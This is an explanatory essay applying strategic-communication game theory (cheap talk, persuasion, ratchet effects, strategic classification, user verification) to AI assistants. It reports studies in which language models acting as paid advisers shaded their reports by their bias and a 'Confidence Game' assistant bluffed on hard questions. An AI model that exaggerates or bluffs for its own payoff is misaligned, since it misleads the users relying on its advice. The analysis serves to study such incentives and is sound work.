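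In a position paper titled *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that displaying an AI system's uncertainty both informs users and, over repeated decisions, shapes their habits of accepting or verifying answers. In a pilot study with 180 participants, they gave feedback after every item and scored the participants' own decisions. Participants verified more often and, according to Arghal and colleagues, accepted wrong recommendations without checking about half as often.

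The assistant in the pilot followed a fixed rule for reporting its uncertainty, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the rule adapted to the users. Participants also learned after every item whether the assistant had been right, which neither the Confidence Game nor Lukyanov's model allows. That feedback may account for much of the improvement, but most people who use an assistant at work don't get it.

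## What more rounds of talk can reveal

In the Confidence Game, a strategic assistant earns its fee whether or not the task suits it, so its interests conflict with the user's on every hard task. The conflict is often smaller. For example, a shopping assistant may earn more by recommending larger storage plans, but lose customers who pay for far more storage than they need. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model shows how much such an adviser can credibly say in one message. Researchers have since studied whether the two sides can do better by talking longer, by making decisions along the way, or by keeping count of earlier advice.

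### How much one message can reveal

Let *k* be the plan size that suits the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every size is equally likely, and only the assistant knows *k*. The assistant sends the user a message, and she then buys a plan of size *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *k*)², and the assistant's is (*a* − *k* − *b*)², where *b* is its *bias*. If *b* = 0.1 and the user needs a plan of size 0.5, the assistant does best when she buys one of size 0.6.

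If she believed exact figures, the assistant would add 0.1 to each of them, so exact figures can't be credible in equilibrium. A vaguer message can be. The assistant names an interval that contains *k*, and she buys the midpoint. When *k* lies on the border between two intervals, the assistant must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its ideal purchase must lie halfway between them. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive from this that each interval must be longer by 4*b* than the one below it. With *N* intervals, the shortest has length

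$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2N(N-1)b}{N},$$

which is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.1 this expression is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so two is the most the assistant can distinguish. The cut is at 0.3, and she buys either 0.15 or 0.65. If she needs exactly 0.3, the assistant would like her to buy 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

Her average loss is then 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice. With a bias of 0.01 the assistant could distinguish seven intervals, and with a bias of 1/4 or more its message conveys no information.

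### Adding a lottery to the conversation

Krishna and Morgan showed in *The Art of Conversation* (2004) that a second round of talk can help. Forges explains in *Games with incomplete information* (2019) that whether the assistant says more in Krishna and Morgan's conversations depends on a lottery that both sides control.

With *b* = 0.1, such a conversation starts with the assistant saying whether *k* is below 0.2. If it is, she buys 0.1. If it isn't, they stop with probability 4/9, and she buys 0.6. With probability 5/9 they continue, and the assistant says whether *k* is below 0.4. She then buys 0.3 if it is and 0.7 if it isn't.

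Suppose that *k* is 0.2, so the assistant's ideal purchase is 0.3. Saying "below" leads to a purchase of 0.1 and a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to a purchase of 0.3 if the conversation continues and 0.6 if it doesn't, which happens with probability 4/9. The average loss is then 4/9 × 0.09, also 0.04. Without the lottery, "above" would lead to the ideal purchase for certain, so the assistant would also say it for values of *k* somewhat below 0.2, but the risk that she buys 0.6 prevents this.

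A *jointly controlled lottery* is one that neither side can fix. For example, both sides name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, add the numbers, and subtract 9 if the sum is above 9. They continue if the result is 5 or less. As long as one side chooses at random, all nine results are equally likely whatever the other does.

The conversation above reduces the user's average loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Maria Goltsman and colleagues proved in 2009 that this loss can't fall below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, even if a trusted mediator collects the assistant's report and passes on a deliberately blurred version. At *b* = 0.1 that limit is 0.03, so no other conversation can do better.

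| Bias *b* | User's loss, best single message | User's loss, best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Conversation matches the best mediator as long as the bias is at most 1/8. For larger biases, up to about 0.35, it still beats a single message, and between 0.25 and 0.35 it conveys information when a single message can't. Forges also reports a 2017 result that, for biases between 1/8 and 0.35, adding another round always improves the best outcome within one class of conversations.

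*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterizes everything that two players, one better informed than the other, can achieve by talking for as long as they like before they act. Their conversations alternate between two kinds of steps. In a signaling step, the listener's belief changes, but the informed player expects the same payoff from every message it might send. In a lottery step, the belief stays the same and the expected payoffs change. In an example by Forges, a job candidate tells an employer which tasks he likes. He does much better when the conversation has no deadline than when it has any fixed maximum number of rounds, even though the conversation without a deadline also always ends.

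These results have limited use for an assistant that earns the same fee whatever the truth is. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid proved that more rounds of talk can't raise such an adviser's best payoff, though they can help the listener. Aumann and Hart also assume that both sides can send messages at the same time. In a chat they take turns, so whoever names a number second can choose the result of the lottery. A random number from an outside source would solve this problem, but people don't normally use one to decide whether an adviser may finish its advice.

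### Making decisions along the way

Talk can reveal much more if the user makes several decisions that depend on the same fact. In *Dynamic strategic information transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2014) study an expert who sends a message before each of a fixed number of decisions. Under certain conditions, the decision-maker eventually learns the exact truth, because what the expert reveals later depends on what the decision-maker did earlier.

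Suppose, for example, that the user's need is 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9, each equally likely, and that she buys one plan this year and another next year. The bias is again 0.1. In the last round, there is no later round to reward honesty, so the assistant will distinguish between two possible needs only if they are at least 0.2 apart. If the need is 0.2, it would rather claim 0.3, but it wouldn't claim 0.9. The first message must therefore group distant values together.

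The assistant first tells her that her need is one of two values. If it says "0.2 or 0.9", she buys 0.55. If it says "0.3 or 0.8", she buys 0.58. Next year it tells her which of the two values is right. Suppose her need is 0.2. If the assistant is honest, its loss is 0.0625 this year and 0.01 next year, or 0.0725 in total. If it instead names the other pair and then claims 0.3, it loses nothing next year but 0.0784 this year, which is slightly more in total. Honesty is also better for the assistant in the other three cases.

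After the assistant says "0.3 or 0.8", the user would minimize her loss this year by buying 0.55. She buys 0.58 because the assistant would otherwise tell her nothing next year. The extra 0.03 raises her loss this year by 0.0009, whereas not knowing which value is right would raise her loss next year by 0.0625.

In a 2011 version of the paper, Golosov and colleagues describe the same two incentives. The expert joins a group of distant types because of the action that follows, and the decision-maker takes that action so that the expert will keep revealing information. They also state that full revelation is impossible if each message must name an unbroken interval.

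Learning everything can leave the user worse off than learning less. In the small example, her losses over both years average 0.093, all from the first purchase, when she doesn't know whether her need is low or high. If the assistant told her only "low" or "high" at the start, which it could do credibly, her losses over both years would total 0.005.

Information can also flow both ways. In the main example of *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018), two players each repeatedly guess the result of a coin toss that only the other has seen. They can't talk, so they can pass on information only through their guesses, which sometimes means making a guess that is probably wrong. If both know which round is the last, they exchange nothing, because neither wants to be the last to give something away. Without a known last round, patient players can exchange nearly everything,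 a little at a time.

### Counting recommendations

In many relationships, each exchange concerns a new fact. An example in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) can describe an assistant that says "buy" or "skip" about one product after another. Half of the products are good. The user gets 2 for buying a good product, 1 for skipping a bad one, and nothing otherwise. The assistant gets 2 whenever the user buys. If she skips, it gets 1.5 when the product is bad and 1 when it is good.

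With a single product, the assistant always gains from a purchase, so its advice is worthless. She buys regardless and gets 1 on average.

Now suppose that she allows 50 "buy" and 50 "skip" recommendations for every 100 products. She follows the advice until the assistant has used up one kind, then applies the other kind to all the remaining products. If the assistant recommends a bad product, it gains 0.5, but it will later be one "buy" short for a good product and lose 1, so it does best by being honest. She averages close to 1.5, and the assistant close to 1.75. The assistant would get 2 if she bought everything, so repetition has helped her and hurt the assistant.

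The quota causes some errors because 100 products rarely include exactly 50 good ones. On average, it makes her treat about 4 of the 100 wrongly. With 20 products and a quota of 10 and 10, she would treat nearly 2 wrongly, or 9 percent.

The assistant must also be patient, or it will use up its "buy" recommendations early. In the smallest version of the scheme, the user follows its advice on one product and makes the opposite choice on the next, whatever that product is. The assistant is honest about the first product only if the next one counts at least two thirds as much to it as the first.

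Renault and colleagues extend the argument to facts that change gradually, so that today's state helps predict tomorrow's. The adviser could then invent a series of states that looks statistically like the real one. It still has reason to be honest if no such invention would benefit it.

In the shopping example, the assistant is honest because it loses more when the user skips a good product than when she skips a bad one. If it earned 2 per sale and nothing otherwise, it would gain equally from good and bad products, and with any impatience at all it would say "buy" about the first 50 products. Margaria and Smolin (2018), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, therefore let the user keep track of the assistant's earnings, which depend only on what she buys. She follows its advice for a while, then ignores it and buys more often or less often until its total earnings return to a target.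 Its advice then no longer affects its total, so it has no reason to lie.

They prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result showing how many outcomes repetition makes possible. If the players are patient enough, they can come close to any feasible payoffs that leave the user at least as well off as she would be without advice. But the assistant in this construction gains nothing by telling the truth rather than lying, so it would lie if doing so brought even a slight benefit that the user hadn't included in the assistant's earnings.

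### When repetition can replace commitment

In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits to a rule for disclosing information before learning the facts. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the idea in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Three in ten defendants are guilty, the prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least one half.

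If the prosecutor could say anything after learning the truth, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would acquit everyone. If he revealed everything, she would convict 30 percent. He does best by committing to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of 100. The probability of guilt among them is one half, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. She decides correctly in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. In the "sure" example, an assistant with commitment bluffed on half of the hard questions for the same reason.

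The decision-maker can gain when the informed adviser commits. In an example by Andrés Salamanca that Forges works through, the adviser does best with commitment, but the decision-maker does best with a mediator. Without communication, the adviser gets 0 and the decision-maker gets 3.6. They get 2 and 3.8 with a single message, 2.5 and 4.1 with a mediator, and 2.8 and 3.8 with commitment. (Forges prints 3.93 for the decision-maker's single-message payoff, but the payoffs in the example give 3.8.)

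A quota might achieve the same result without commitment. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, considers a sender who never sees what the receiver does, like an assistant that never learns whether the user followed its advice. Suppose the judge accepts the word "guilty" for 60 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor doesn't care which 60 she convicts, so he may as well choose them by the rule he would have committed to. Jain proves that repetition can replace commitment completely in this way when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, but only in part when it does.

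Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Jain reports that they studied independent cases and showed that repetition doesn't help such a sender at all in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The results differ because they set different standards for the receiver's behavior. Suppose the prosecutor ignores the evidence and calls the first 60 defendants guilty. To enforce the quota, the judge must convict people she thinks are probably innocent. The prosecutor never sees her verdicts, so convicting them can't influence what he says later, and she would do better to acquit. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore rules the quota out. Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, which allows small departures from the best strategy and doesn't require good decisions after every possible history. If the prosecutor follows the rule, the quota affects only a small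 share of cases near the end of each block, so enforcing it lowers the judge's payoff only slightly.

For an assistant, the answer probably depends on who receives the advice. A person who notices that the remaining recommendations have become meaningless will use her own judgment, as Kuvalekar and his co-authors assume. A company with a fixed purchasing rule might enforce a quota automatically, in which case the company would have made a commitment.

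### Threats that both sides would rather forget

Several of these arrangements rely on a threat to end useful communication forever. Carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, so after a violation both would prefer to start again. If they expect to do that, the threat doesn't deter violations.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study repeated advice on new, independent problems when both sides can see how the other behaved in the past. They require that an equilibrium never lead to a situation in which both players would rather switch to another part of the same equilibrium. If threats were certain to be carried out, the decision-maker could get the best possible advice and use it entirely to her own advantage. When the players can renegotiate, she can't get close to that outcome.

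The agreement that lasts is typically a compromise. With a bias of 0.1, a user who needs a plan of size 0.5 might regularly buy 0.54. The assistant could report 0.5 and she could add 0.04, or it could report 0.54 and she could buy that amount as if she believed it. If the assistant breaks the agreement, she buys too little whenever her need is high, which hurts the assistant more than it hurts her.

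Their equilibria depend on both sides eventually learning the truth, which often doesn't happen with real advice. But the point about threats seems to apply to assistants. A user who catches her assistant exaggerating may swear never to listen to it again, but if it is still useful tomorrow, she will probably go back to it.

### Several biased advisers

A user who can't discipline one adviser may be able to consult several. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel, Roth and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who talks to several AI systems, none of which fully shares her interests. Each provider commits in advance to how its system will converse. The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs approximately matches the user's.

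The storage example meets this condition if one assistant has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of −0.1, perhaps because it works for a company that wants to save on storage. The average of their losses is

$$\tfrac12(a-k-b)^2+\tfrac12(a-k+b)^2=(a-k)^2+b^2,$$

which is the user's own loss plus a constant. Suppose that she is doing worse than she would if she knew *k*. The average loss of the two assistants must then also be higher than it would be if she knew, so at least one of them would gain by telling her. Both can therefore keep the truth from her only if doing so costs her nothing.

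This argument requires that the user can recognize and use the truth when one system offers it, and it fails if all the biases point the same way. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every weighted average of the two is still a bias toward plans that are too large. Competition between assistants that all flatter their users, or all earn commissions, therefore gives no such guarantee.

### Language models as biased advisers

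Hasani Balyani and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. None of these is among today's leading models. The researchers told each model the true state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. They used five biases from 0 to 0.12, three versions of the instructions and 200 states, for a total of 12,000 messages.

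The messages were scored on how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything, to the nearest twentieth). With a bias of 0.01, they scored 0.94, whereas the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53. With a bias of 0.12, they scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of to be honest made almost no difference.

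Their planned main measure, the number of distinguishable intervals, didn't show this. It stayed close to two throughout, even with no bias, when the messages revealed nearly everything, so it is a poor measure of messages that consist of precise numbers. Llama also failed 14 of 15 questions that tested whether it understood the game, but the result holds when Llama is excluded.

On average, the models reported roughly the true state plus their bias, so the paper's title overstates their honesty by calling such advisers truthful. A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Taking the number at face value leads the user to do exactly what is best for the adviser, so the models behaved as a selfish adviser would toward someone gullible. In equilibrium, the user would subtract the bias, the adviser would add more, and precise numbers would lose their meaning.

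In the Confidence Game experiment, the incentives did make the reports less informative. Its instructions required the model to estimate what each report would earn before choosing one, which may explain the difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested only single messages, so their results don't show whether the models would exaggerate more once a user began to correct for their bias.

### Applying the theory to real conversations

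Except for the competition result, all these models assume that the user knows the adviser's bias. Users of real assistants rarely know it. Suppose a user thinks the assistant's bias may be either 0 or 0.12. A report of 0.52 could then mean that she needs 0.52 or 0.40. Sobel's model of credibility, in which the adviser may be a friend or an enemy, is an extreme case of the same problem.

Knowing an expert's bias helps people to some extent. In a laboratory game by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options, and participants who knew that the expert favored one of them partly discounted a recommendation for it. An assistant that disclosed its commissions would let users discount its recommendations in the same way.

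Patience is hard to assume in either the user or the assistant. The folk theorems apply to players who value the distant future almost as much as the present, while many users ask a few questions and leave. Krishna and Morgan's model doesn't require patient players, because each conversation ends in a single decision, but it also gives the smallest gains.

Counting requires a user to know what the right frequency is. If she asks an assistant about ten business plans and it praises nine, she can't tell whether it is flattering her or whether she has good ideas. The plans she asks about aren't a random sample either. A company or an outside auditor with thousands of conversations can judge this better. If experts reviewed a random sample of those plans and found half of them good, an assistant that praised 90 percent of the sample would clearly be biased. But an assistant could pass this test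 by praising a random half of the plans, so the auditor would also have to check whether it praised the right ones.

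## Users who act with the system's memory in mind

In the storage example, the assistant had private information about what size of plan the user needed, and she had to decide how far to trust the assistant. Often the user has the private information, such as how much she would pay or why she is asking. A system that records what she does can infer some of this, and if she expects it to, she may behave differently from the start.

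### The ratchet effect

In centrally planned economies, a factory that produced a lot one year could expect more demanding terms the next, so managers held output down. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in a game where the planner can't commit to how it will revise the firm's rewards. The 1983 version of the paper shows why a productive firm has an incentive to hide its productivity. In a single period, the more the planner believes the firm is unproductive, the higher the bonus it pays for extra output, and the more a productive firm earns.

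The same thing can happen between a seller and a regular customer. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, consider a buyer who alone knows how much she values a service. Trade gradually reveals part of that value to the seller, who may be unable to promise not to take advantage of the information.

Suppose, for example, that a shop's assistant offers a user one meal box this week and another next week, and sets each price for her individually. A box is worth 10 to keen users and 4 to casual ones. Half of the users are keen, and the boxes cost the shop nothing. If the shop kept no records, it would charge 10 both weeks and sell only to keen users, because that earns an average of 5 per user each week, while a price of 4 would earn only 4.

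With records, the shop can charge 10 this week, see who buys, and then charge each user what the box is worth to her. This works if users don't think ahead. But a keen user who thinks ahead will notice that refusing this week makes her look casual, so she would get next week's box for 4 and gain 6. If she buys this week, she will pay 10 for next week's box and gain nothing from it. So she won't buy this week unless the price is 4 or less.

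If the shop charges between 4 and 10 in the first week, at most a third of keen users buy in equilibrium. If more did, a refusal would signal a casual user strongly enough that the shop would cut its second-week price for those who refused, and then every keen user would wait for the lower price. The shop earns at most 6.7 per user with such a first-week price. It earns more by charging everyone 4 in the first week, which reveals nothing about who is keen, and 10 in the second.

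| Does the shop use its records? | Do users think ahead? | Shop's earnings per user | Keen user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, and it has committed not to | Yes or no | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 6 |

When users think ahead, the shop would be better off without its records, and it would pay up to 1 per user for a way to convince users that it will delete the records. But keen users benefit from the shop's memory because it has to charge them less at the start.

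The result depends on how much users care about later rounds. If a keen user cared only half as much about next week as about this week, she would reveal that she is keen this week at any price up to 7. The shop pays for this information through the discount from 10 to 7. Freixas and colleagues find that the planner may likewise choose a scheme that is worse for it in the short run to make the firm reveal its productivity.

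### When the system wants to please her

Unlike the shop, which uses what it learns against the user, a film or music service mostly aims to recommend things she enjoys. She may still have a reason to mislead it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game between a user and a platform. The platform commits to an algorithm and to a list of user models, which are the kinds of user it considers possible. It starts with a belief about which model fits her and updates that belief by Bayes' rule each time she responds to a recommendation.

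A *naive* user does whatever pays best at the moment, like the myopic players in earlier examples. A *strategic* user knows the platform's rule and picks a way of behaving *q* with the best long-run result:

$$q^*\in\arg\max_q\ \min_{\mu}\ \overline U(p_\mu,q).$$

In this formula, *μ* ranges over the beliefs the platform could settle on if she behaves according to *q*, and *p<sub>μ</sub>* denotes the recommendations it makes with that belief. Her payoff *Ū* includes a cost for departing from naive behavior. She considers only which belief the platform settles on, not how long it takes, so a longer wait before the platform uses her data can't stop her from strategizing.

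Their main example is a film service that classifies every user as a horror fan, a comedy fan or someone who watches anything. Suppose it has 50 films of each genre, and a user likes 40 of the horror films and 5 of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as someone who watches anything. Half of her recommendations are then comedies, and she likes 45 percent of what she sees. If she never clicks on a comedy, the service classifies her as a horror fan, and she likes about 80 percent. She misses five comedies she would have enjoyed, but she gets better recommendations overall, and the service also benefits because it earns money from clicks.

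Cen and colleagues prove that if the two payoffs are identical, strategizing never makes the platform worse off, as long as the platform keeps its algorithm fixed. But strategizing can mislead a platform that is considering a change. From its records, the service would infer that this user would never click on a comedy, when in fact she would click on one in ten if her clicks didn't affect her feed. It would therefore misjudge how she would respond if it dropped some of its horror films. Cen and colleagues construct cases where the platform predicts that a new algorithm will reduce its payoff, although the algorithm would raise it. Even a tiny change in the algorithm can produce errors close to the largest possible. The result holds even when the platform's user models can describe almost any behavior.

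Adding user models can also hurt the platform. The horror fan benefits from being misread. If the platform adds a model that fits her clicks better but leads to worse recommendations, she has to distort her behavior further to get a feed she likes. With naive users, by contrast, the platform can predict a new algorithm's effect as accurately as it wants by refining its models.

Cen and colleagues expect that if a platform responds to strategic users by tracking behavior they control less carefully, such as how long they pause on a post, users will find out and start controlling that too. They recommend making strategizing unnecessary instead. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if users gain nothing by strategizing and a naive user gets a long-run payoff of at least *κ*. The second condition is needed because a service that recommends only videos everyone hates also gives users no reason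 to strategize.

Cen and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to let users choose between several algorithms, such as a personalized and a chronological feed. A user can then pick the feed that suits her current mood, so the platform doesn't have to guess it. The other is to give users an easy way to report that the platform has misunderstood them. Both seem sensible, but the paper doesn't test them, and both could fail. If the platform treats a user's choice of feed or her complaint as more data about her tastes, she again has a reason to act strategically.

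### Listeners who train their music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online. After removing participants with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior, they analyzed data from the remaining 657.

Participants listened to two five-minute sessions of songs and could like, dislike, skip or replay them. The researchers told half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, a third of participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third were told neither. The player chose every song at random, so any difference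 in behavior had to come from what people believed.

Participants who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have gone through the songs quickly to give the algorithm more information, and to have enjoyed them somewhat less as a result.

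The second comparison is the better evidence, because the first could partly reflect participants doing what the instructions seemed to ask of them. Cen and colleagues point out that people who read about listening time gave fewer likes than those who read nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. That is a reasonable argument, but reading about listening time may also have distracted participants from giving likes. The evidence of strategic behavior would be stronger if the information had mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, since only they could gain from it. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants brought habits from their own music services, which may be right.

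In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described strategizing on the platforms they normally use, 28 percent didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Some participants said they don't press "like" on songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others keep several accounts or use private browsing for anything they don't want the algorithm to remember.

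The experiment can't show whether any of this works, because the participants' behavior had no effect on the songs they heard. The researchers also told participants what the algorithm tracked, which real platforms rarely do. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found that people respond imperfectly even with such information. Participants in their user study underestimated the most important factor in an algorithm's decision and overestimated the least important one, and these errors grew as the algorithm became more complex.

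### Faking, improving and stricter rules

Many systems decide whether to give a user something, such as a loan, instead of predicting what she likes. Applicants change the information the system uses to get a favorable decision, a problem computer scientists call *strategic classification*. Some of these changes are real improvements, and others are faked.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models how lenders and applicants adapt to each other over time. Strategies that earn more than average spread, without anyone calculating an equilibrium. Good applicants, who can repay a loan, can apply as they are or spend 5 on a stronger application. Bad applicants can spend 1 on faking or 5 on becoming able to repay. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. The lender gains 10 if the applicant can repay and loses 50 otherwise.

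Moderate lenders accept good applicants as they are but can't detect fakes. Strict lenders accept only good applicants who have strengthened their applications. If half of the applicants are good and the other half fake their applications, a moderate lender loses 20 per applicant on average. Strict lenders therefore take over, and good applicants have to spend 5 to prove that they were already good. Bad applicants have no reason to improve, because each kind of lender treats fakers and improvers alike, and faking is cheaper. Every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried led to this outcome.

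Moderate lenders can survive only if the share of good applicants is more than

$$\frac{50}{50+10}=\frac56.$$

The user in the "sure" example applied the same rule when she relied on an answer only if its probability of being right was at least 7/(7 + 3).

If moderate lenders could spot every fake, 96 percent of starting points would lead to a state where all lenders are moderate, good applicants apply as they are, and bad ones improve. Perfect detection is unrealistic, so Couto and colleagues also consider *recourse*, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept them once they have improved. From most starting points, all bad applicants then improve, though good ones still have to strengthen their applications.

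From other starting points, the behavior of lenders and bad applicants cycles. When nearly all lenders are moderate, faking spreads, so lenders become stricter and applicants go back to improving. Lenders then relax because they are losing good customers. With the numbers above, the cycles center on 92 percent moderate lenders and 20 percent of bad applicants faking. Good applicants do better here than in the other outcome because they can apply as they are. Couto and colleagues also report that retraining an algorithm faster can backfire, leading to states where unqualified applicants mostly game it.

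Recourse works in this model because strict lenders can explain their criteria and still catch people who fake their answers. A lender that explained its criteria but couldn't check the answers would teach people what to fake.

### What people might hide from an assistant

These studies cover factories, music and loans. They don't show how often people behave strategically toward a chat assistant that remembers them, so applying their findings to assistants takes some guesswork.

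The ratchet effect gives users a reason to withhold information that the assistant, or the company behind it, could later use against them. A user who asks a shopping assistant for the best laptop under $2,000 reveals that she can spend that much. If the assistant earns commissions and remembers her budget, it may suggest more expensive products to her for years. She would be wise to name a lower figure, but if most users do, the assistant will learn to treat "under $1,200" as a sign of a somewhat higher budget.

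The film example suggests that she may also hide things from an assistant that is only trying to help. Suppose she wants to ask about a rare disease because her neighbor has it. If the assistant might take the question to be about her own health and bring it up later, she may ask in a private window or not ask at all. Someone who wants short answers may avoid asking for a long one, or complain about length more strongly than she feels, to make sure the assistant remembers the preference.

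In a conversation, unlike in a feed of films, she can explain herself. She can say that the question is about her neighbor and ask the assistant not to remember it. This is cheap talk, but she has no reason to lie and the assistant has no reason to doubt her, so it should work if the memory system stores the explanation or leaves the question out. An explanation won't help her with the commission-earning assistant, because a user with more money would also say "that's really all I can spend."

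Selective withholding also distorts the developer's data. Suppose that 30 of every 100 questions are sensitive, and users ask 20 of those in a mode that keeps no record. The developer then sees 10 sensitive questions among 80, or 12.5 percent, and may conclude that few people want help with such things. If it then spends less on improving those answers, it will serve the most careful users even worse.

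Letting users see and delete what an assistant has stored would be a form of the feedback that Cen and colleagues recommend. It would help with honest misunderstandings but do less to reduce the ratchet effect, because a user can't easily tell whether a deleted fact still affects the company's offers.

### Claiming a purpose and proving it

When a request could be dangerous, the assistant has to judge why the user is making it. Suppose 100 people ask how to exploit the same software flaw, 95 to protect their own systems and 5 to attack someone else's. Helping a legitimate user is worth 1, and helping an attacker does harm worth 99, so the assistant should help only if the probability that the user is legitimate is at least 0.99.

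If the assistant only asks people for their purpose, all 100 will say they are protecting their own systems, so the probability stays at 0.95 and it should refuse everyone. Asking for more detail helps only if attackers find the detail harder to supply than honest users do. A convincing story about a job in network security takes some effort to invent the first time, but people can copy one that worked.

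Verified access can separate the two groups for the same reason education did in Spence's model. Proof of employment at a security firm is easy to provide for someone who works there and hard for someone who doesn't. Suppose that 80 percent of legitimate users, or 76 people, can verify themselves and that no attacker can. The assistant can now help those 76, whereas before it could help nobody. The check can even let through up to about 15 percent of attackers, since helping 76 legitimate users makes up for helping 0.77 attackers at these odds.

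The other 19 legitimate users still get no help, perhaps because they are students, work for themselves, or don't want to give a company their identity papers. They are no worse off than before for this request, but they may be for a milder one. Suppose that helping an attacker with the milder request does harm of only 9, so the assistant needs a probability of 0.9 that the user is legitimate.

| | Dangerous request | Milder request |
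|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to help | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without verification | Refuses all 100 | Helps all 100 |
| With verification, 76 verified users | Helps | Helps |
| With verification, 24 unverified users | Refuses | Refuses |

Before verification, an anonymous user had a 95 percent chance of being legitimate, so the assistant helped with the milder request. Once 76 legitimate users have verified themselves, only 19 of the remaining 24, or 79 percent, are legitimate, and the assistant should refuse them. The unverified users have done nothing differently, but being unverified is now evidence of bad intentions.

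Making verification easier helps the people who can newly use it and hurts those who still can't. If a second route, such as a reference from a known researcher, verified 15 of the 19, the other 4 would be left in a group with 5 attackers. Fewer people would lose out, but the assistant would have even less reason to believe them. The developer can limit this harm by requiring verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse to everyone, and ignoring the lack of verification everywhere else. In the milder case, this rule would give up some benefit, because helping all 100 users is worth 95 − 45, or 50, while helping only the verified users is worth 76. A developer that counts all harms and benefits equally would therefore require verification there too and accept the loss to the 19.

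A user with verified credentials may still intend harm. A security professional can attack people, and a criminal can buy or steal a verified account. Verification still helps because it makes a user's history matter. An anonymous user who gets caught can open a new account and start again from the system's prior belief about new users, but a verified user may lose access that she can't easily regain.

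Explaining refusals is also safer when the assistant can verify users' claims. If it tells a refused user that it would help a nurse, she will claim to be one in her next message. Telling her how to prove that she is a nurse helps real nurses and teaches impostors little, just as recourse worked for lenders that could still catch fakes.

But a verified user has more to fear from the assistant's memory. If one odd question might lose her the access she needs for her job, she may stop asking odd questions, including legitimate ones. A researcher studying a new kind of attack has to ask about things that look suspicious, so she may leave her most important work out of the conversation. The developer could reduce this fear by committing to rules for when users lose access and having a person review each case, so that users don't have to guess how the system will interpret their records.

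## When user and assistant want the same thing

A user who asks about her neighbor's rare disease has no reason to mislead a helpful assistant, and the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. They can still misunderstand each other. She may say "tidy this up" and mean "make it shorter", while the assistant only corrects the grammar. When a user and an assistant share an aim, their remaining problem is coordination, because both have to interpret the user's words and actions in the same way.

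### Learning a code from nothing

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win if the receiver picks it. The signals have no meaning at the start. Lewis called a pair of strategies with which the players always win a *signaling system*. With two states and two signals there are two such systems, and nothing favors one over the other.

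Players who could confer would agree on what each signal means. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) asks whether players who can't confer, and who hardly reason, will still arrive at shared meanings. Suppose a user wants her text shortened half the time and corrected half the time, but can ask only by saying "tidy" or "polish". She has one urn for each thing she might want, holding balls marked with the two words. The assistant has one urn for each word, holding balls marked "shorten" and "correct". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind.

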